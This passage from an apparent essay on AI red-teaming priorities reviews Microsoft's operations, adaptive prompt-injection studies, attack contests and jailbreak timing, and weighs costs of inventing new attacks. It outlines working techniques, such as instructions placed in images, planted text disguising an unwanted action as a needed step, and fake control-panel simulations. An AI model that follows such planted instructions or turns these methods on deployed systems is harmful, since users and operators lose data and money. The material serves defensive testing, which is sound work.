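*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes a similar criticism on different grounds. It traces red teaming to Prussian war games and describes it as questioning a plan's assumptions, ideally before anyone builds anything. It argues that current practice "overindexes on model-specific behaviors" and proposes red teaming at every stage of a system's life, from the first idea through data and design to retirement. At the first stage, for instance, the team would ask whether the product needs AI.

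This would correct the focus on models, but it wouldn't necessarily lead a team to give likely attackers more attention. A team that has to cover seven stages on a fixed budget, including questions about law and company incentives, could have less time to imitate a refund fraudster. The paper does say that future success will probably depend on practical work against real attacks, which are often less sophisticated than academic ones.

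The focus on the model also appears outside academic research. Staff from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, attended the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference. In the vast majority of their conversations there, they write in *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, people took "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a language model with prompts. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on interviews and a literature survey, also found that prompting was the dominant method. However, conversations and interviews can't show how much of red teams' work is spent on the model.

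### How Microsoft's team chooses

Microsoft has published the fullest account of how a working team makes these choices. By October 2024 its AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each operation by the system, the actor the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques they use, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact.

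The team starts planning from the impact, which is the last step of an attack. It asks what harm the product could do in its setting and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The setting matters because the same language model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records, and a leak from the second product would be far worse. For the shop, the team would begin with "someone takes $20,000 in refunds" and list the ways to do it, including persuading the agent and stealing a staff password.

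The team also drops attacks that rely on abilities the system lacks. For example, a small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text, can't follow instructions written in it.

In one operation, the team examined an AI application that processes video and found that it used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common open-source video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the service send requests to internal machines that outsiders can't reach. This type of flaw is well known in ordinary web software and didn't involve the language model. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

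A team that only typed prompts would not have found this flaw, but a scan for outdated software might have. Scanning is one of the four stages missing from the AI papers. The finding was also easy to act on, whereas many weaknesses in models have no known fix.

Other cases did involve the model, but the methods were still simple. An image-reading model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when testers placed the same instructions on a picture. In another operation, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the application write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private data. They wrote all the prompts by hand, and no single step was very sophisticated, but the attack depended on knowing how the parts of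 the application fitted together.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that red teams should prioritize simple techniques and attacks on whole systems, because real adversaries are more likely to attempt them. They found that basic methods often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. They don't report success rates for either kind of method, or the share of serious findings that came from ordinary software flaws, so readers have to trust the team's account of its experience. Microsoft also chose which five cases to publish.

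The actor in Microsoft's scheme can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Testers also imitate users in distress, and they once sent an image generator each of a set of prompts 50 times to see which genders it gave to bosses and secretaries. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it. Ordinary users also vastly outnumber attackers, so the number of attempts in the expected-loss formula is very large. A red team that corrected all three faults but imitated only criminals would miss the failures that ordinary users trigger.

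### Do papers show how teams spend their time?

Most of the evidence that red teams neglect likely attackers comes from published papers, which may misrepresent the teams' priorities because conferences favor new results. Suppose a company's red team runs 100 projects in a year, of which 20 develop new attacks and 80 rerun known ones. If it publishes ten of the new attacks and one routine project, ten of its eleven papers will be about new attacks, even though four-fifths of its work was routine.

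This answers the complaint about novelty well, but it answers the other two less well. A new attack on a whole product is as publishable as a new attack on a model. Cybersecurity researchers need new results too, and their papers still covered more of an engagement, though that may be partly because an older field publishes more about its methods. Researchers can also name an attacker and still meet the demand for novelty.

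Access probably explains more of the focus on models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but Apruzzese and colleagues found that few real systems are open to researchers and that realistic copies are hard to build. They asked companies to cooperate more with universities. Microsoft now has such a programme, the External Red Team Alliance. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) describes it as a partnership with universities and regional experts.

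Companies have access to their own systems, but testing an entire system is expensive. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* lists prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full stack. A buyer who needs a report for a regulator or a customer may well choose the cheaper option.

Some people also defend the focus on models as a sensible division of labour. They argue that AI fails so differently from other software that it needs its own specialists, and that the company's ordinary security staff can look after the rest. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't keep to this division and that parts which are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Both sides are partly right. Ordinary security staff could have found the FFmpeg flaw without knowing anything about AI. But the attack that made an application write its own malicious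 script crossed from the model into the software and back, so two separate teams could each have approved their half.

The public record may also leave out good work. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) acknowledge that companies may be using red teaming effectively in private, but they say public claims that it can address every risk "verge on security theater". Outsiders can't tell which teams work well in private.

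Microsoft comes closest to publishing the relevant figures, with a chart of the shares of its operations that looked for security flaws and for harmful content. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, and it has since tested increasingly for harmful content. But an operation can last an afternoon or a month, and the chart doesn't divide the work by type of attack. A table showing the hours spent on each type of attack, and how many of the resulting findings led to a fix, would be far better evidence than another count of papers.

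Even if company teams have better priorities than researchers, they use the researchers' attacks. PyRIT, Microsoft's free red-teaming tool, includes several automated attacks from published papers, and the ones its team lists by name all work through prompts. Sinha and colleagues found that open-source AI tools in general focus on the model and leave out most of the software around it. With such tools, a tester can send a thousand prompts in minutes but has to check software such as a refund system by hand or with tools borrowed from another field. Testers will often choose prompts because they take less effort.

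## When new and adaptive attacks deserve the effort

A red team that took its critics too literally and only reran attacks somebody had already used would learn very little about an attacker who responds to a refusal by trying something slightly different.

An attack can be new in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven. A tester attacking the refund agent who changes the story from a broken whisk to a late parcel has written a new template. A new family is a method that nobody has published. In an adaptive attack, the tester sends the whisk story, reads the refusal, and rewrites the story to get around whatever the agent objected to. This fits the wording to that agent's defence, but the attack needn't be a new template or a new family.

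### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

The best-known evidence for adaptive attacks comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences of four types:

- prompts that remind the model what its real task is
- training on examples of attacks
- separate filters that look for attacks in the text
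- traps that depend on something the attacker doesn't know, such as a hidden key

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of the defences. Every attack followed the same loop of proposing a prompt, scoring the result, keeping the promising attempts and revising them. Depending on the defence, the revisions came from a gradient calculation, reinforcement learning, a language model or people.

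The table shows some results on AgentDojo, a public test set that tests whether planted text can misdirect an agent that has email and other tools. The fixed attack is the test set's standard template. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
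|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (trap) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so a team relying on it would have given every defence in the table a perfect score on that model. With the adaptive attack, Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to just under half, while PromptGuard made no difference. PIGuard was also the most effective defence on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

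Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. When attacking filters, their attack program could also see the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker usually can't. Still, successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 tries to reach the first success, depending on the combination of model and defence, and a determined fraudster could make that many by hand.

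The search program tried many approaches, including encodings, foreign languages and fake system logs, but the researchers didn't notice any completely new strategy. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that it's worth revising existing attacks, but hardly any evidence that it's worth trying to invent new types.

The study also included a competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the program attempted, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. But this compares the combined results of a crowd with a single run of a search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the program beat the other two, so a company with one tester shouldn't expect the crowd's results.

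### What later tests found

In most 2026 experiments, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, though the size of the difference varied. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a paper from June 2026, compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

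*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of stopping a model from leaking secrets, using more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that worked used ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This defence would suit the baking website, since code can search each answer for the secret recipe. It would help less with the refund agent, which can lose money without saying anything forbidden.

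Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks couldn't succeed against such defences in most of the scenarios. Fixing the plan also prevents the agent from doing some useful tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) proposes a procedure for testing defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model, and describes their resistance to strong adaptive attacks as unknown.

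The most recent test gives the strongest reason to doubt that the newest models have solved prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built 100 scenarios in which planted text is meant to make an agent take an unrelated action, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

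With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, the group succeeded in 34% of scenarios against another copy of Gemini 4 Argon and in 99% against three open-weight models. The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. Within the first 150 attempts, Argon succeeded against its copy in 13% of scenarios, while three older Gemini models attacking the same target succeeded in none. A team that tests a new model with last year's attacking model may therefore get a reassuring result only because the attacker is too weak.

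These rates don't carry over directly to a finished product. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and most of the target actions were harmless, which made the agent less likely to refuse. A separate test used malicious goals, an older Gemini model with its outside defences on, an open-weight attacker and only 25 attempts. The attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios.

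Even here, the successful methods were familiar. Argon was better than weaker attackers at making the unwanted action look like a step the agent needed for its real task. The same trick had appeared in the 2025 search, and it kept working because a more capable attacker kept improving the wording.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

Adapting an attack to one model takes effort, so it helps if the attack also works on other models. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, tested this with the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes in March and April 2025, making 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk who must not reveal other patients' records.

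More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The published success rates are higher because they are calculated per session, not per attempt. They average 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The gap also appears within categories, so easier goals don't fully explain it. For getting an agent to take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. That is a reason for a team whose agent reads strangers' text to test indirect attacks early.

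The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. Within ten tries, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours, including some that hadn't been in the contest. One template, in which only the harmful request had to be changed, worked for 58% of behaviours on one Gemini model and 33% on a Llama model.

A follow-up contest showed more clearly which attacks transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

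The researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and replayed them on the other models, where their success rates ranged from 44% to 81%. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten a Qwen model worked on Opus. The numbers may be somewhat inflated because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another. The sample of 44 attacks is also small.

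A team with several products should develop its attacks on its most resistant model, then try the successful ones on the others. It may learn nothing about a strong model from twenty rewordings that all beat a weak one. If a supplier also runs agents on four other models, an attack that beats the most resistant model should work on roughly two or three of those four.

A team with a single product can benefit from attacks that transfer between tasks. In the follow-up contest, the most widely effective family of attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. It worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. One test from such a family can reveal a weakness in how a product handles refunds, customer records and email.

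Old attacks eventually become less effective. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the attacks replayed from this contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, and they take this as a sign that human red teaming is close to its limit. That conclusion may be too strong, because replaying people's old attacks is different from letting them work on the new model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers ran further rounds up to August 2026 and have since started a bounty on agent products in actual use.

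### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model using a publicly known weakness. The later model took them more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new jailbreak. This is the best evidence here for inventing attacks, because known ones apparently weren't enough for the later model.

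How long a jailbreak takes depends heavily on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put most of their effort into defending against biological misuse.

The latest figures are for cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's July 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, but its testers had extensive inside access.

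A time like this is more useful for a decision than a count of templates because it can be used directly in the attacker's calculation. The fraudster who values their time at $25 an hour can get $650 of net value from an open-weight model. The elaborate jailbreak had a 60% chance of producing software worth $2,000, with $100 of other costs, so it beats the open-weight model only if it takes less than 18 hours. Someone as fast as the institute's experts would need about seven hours and net $925, so they would use the jailbreak. Someone five times slower would net only $225 from it and would choose the open-weight model.

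A result such as "the model resisted 480 of 500 templates" doesn't show how much effort it takes to break the product. The 20 successful templates might be ones that anyone could find online in five minutes, or ones that took a specialist a month to develop. Adding 500 rewordings of a failed attack would also improve the score without making the product any harder to break.

Time is also an imperfect measure. The UK AI Security Institute's experts have broken many models before and would be faster than most attackers. A single result could also be luck, so a team should time several testers and include unsuccessful attempts, recorded as "more than 40 hours", for example. Automation makes human hours less informative. In February 2026 the institute announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks automatically, so a team needs to record computing costs as well.

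FAR.AI measures the attacker's cost in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The institute had broken GPT-5.6 before its launch, when it had better access, so a report that a model withstood attacks should always state how hard the testers tried.

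### Does early research buy time?

One argument for inventing attacks is that criminals eventually copy researchers. If a red team finds an attack a year before criminals do, the developer has a year to fix the weakness. The UK AI Security Institute similarly argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay the date when a dangerous capability becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives society time to prepare.

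No one appears to have published a measurement of how long criminals take to adopt attacks on AI from research, or of how many they ever adopt. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. If most research attacks never spread, a team could spend years preparing for attacks that nobody makes.

Early work also only helps if the repair is slow. A team could estimate its benefit as

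loss avoided = chance that criminals adopt the attack × (repair time − warning time) × loss per month

The warning time is the gap between the first sighting and widespread use. Suppose that a developer needs four months to retrain a model, would get one month's warning, and would lose $50,000 a month. If there is a 20% chance that criminals adopt the attack, finding it early saves $30,000. The shop with the refund agent can introduce staff approval within a week, so it would save nothing and might as well wait for the first sighting. (These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that somebody notices the first attacks.)

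Finding an attack early gives defenders time to prepare, but publishing it can take that time away. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attacking agents a library of strategies that had worked before. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the library raised a weaker attacker's success rate from 9% to 27%, but a stronger attacker's only from 65% to 66%. A public library of attacks would probably also help unskilled people the most, and they far outnumber skilled ones.

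Nasr and colleagues think that keeping attacks secret is more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would go on releasing defences that only look strong. Secrecy also makes research harder. Kurakin and colleagues could find only one adaptive attacker with public code, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues reached a reasonable compromise by publishing their test environment but withholding most of the attacks. They gave each participating developer the attacks that worked on its own models. They publicly released only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on a Qwen model but not on any closed model. A red team can do much the same, since usually only a few people can fix a weakness and the team knows who they are.

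### Attackers too rare to see

Another argument for testing new and adaptive attacks is that some attackers are rare but skilled, up to a state agency with a team dedicated to one target. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that such an attacker costs a company $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, ten times that of plain persuasion in the refund example. Yet the company has a 90% chance of seeing no such attack in five years, in which case its records would look the same as those of a company that no skilled attacker will ever target.

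But this argument works for every attack anyone can imagine. If the true chance is 0.02%, the expected loss is only $200, and five years without an incident would not show which figure is right. A skilled attacker might also ignore the model and steal a staff password, just as the vandal knocks over the stop sign.

The contests help somewhat because they show what unusually good attackers can do. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, each of the four most widely useful attack families came from a single person. The average participant's success rate is therefore a poor guide to the best participant's, and one person's method can spread. But these people were competing for prizes, so a team still needs some reason to believe that someone with that ability wants to attack its product.

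Rare attack skills can also become common. Gemini 4 Argon's results depended on running the model without its safety filters, which outsiders may not be able to do. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, each succeeded against Argon in about 3% of scenarios. A team can run attackers like these itself, which is easier than guessing what a highly skilled outsider would do.

For the most severe losses, it may be better to limit the damage than to look for the attack. A $500 daily limit on what the refund agent can pay out caps the shop's losses from attacks nobody has thought of yet, as well as from the ones its testers know.

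### Defences that learn the wording

The strongest argument for unfamiliar attacks is that a defence may be overfitted to familiar ones. Nasr and colleagues' data include something close to a controlled experiment on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. The training cut the fixed template's success rate from 35% to 5%, which on its own would suggest that most of the problem was gone, but the adaptive attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 96%.

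*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* gives a likely reason, which is that training on attacks remains brittle when the examples cover too few strategies. Adding many rewordings of one attack doesn't fix this, because they all use the same strategy.

Learning the wording of attacks may still be worth a lot. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from a few dozen templates, and a model that had memorised those templates would ignore nearly all of the injections made from them. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. MetaSecAlign's training also slowed the adaptive attack, raising the median number of tries from 14 to 37. That could be a big improvement against an attacker who gets banned after 20 refusals.

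A team can check whether a defence has memorised known attacks without inventing new ones. The team picks ten attacks that the defence blocks, rewords each one several times without changing the method, and compares the success rates. If the originals succeed 1% of the time and the reworded versions 30%, the defence has mostly learned the wording. If both stay near 1%, the team should have an adaptive attacker try to break the defence before paying anyone to invent a new family of attacks.

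### When to build a new attack

Teams should run adaptive tests whenever they add a defence, because the old ranking of attacks may no longer apply. The attacker in these tests should know how the defence works, unless the team has good reason to think real attackers won't find out. The attacker should also get as many tries as the person in the threat model would.

New templates are rarely worth a separate project, because the search programs produce hundreds of them and the useful ones come from responding to a particular target.

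A new family costs much more, so it should meet stricter conditions:

- Known families have failed, even after the team adapted them for as long as a likely attacker would.
- Somebody has a reason to use the new attack when they could steal a password or download a different model.
- A success would lead to a repair that stops more than one wording, and existing evidence doesn't already justify that repair.
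- Waiting for the first sighting would be too late, because the repair is slow or a single success does severe harm.

Inventing a new attack family can still cost more than it is worth. The refund agent in the earlier example has a 30% chance of having a weakness that would lose the shop $100,000 and cost $40,000 to repair. Inventing a family takes 15 days, or $22,500, and has a one-in-four chance of exposing the weakness if it is there. By the same calculation as before, the attempt is worth only $4,500 to the shop, so the shop shouldn't make it. A supplier that runs the same agent for ten such shops should, because the same 15 days of work would gain them $45,000 in total.
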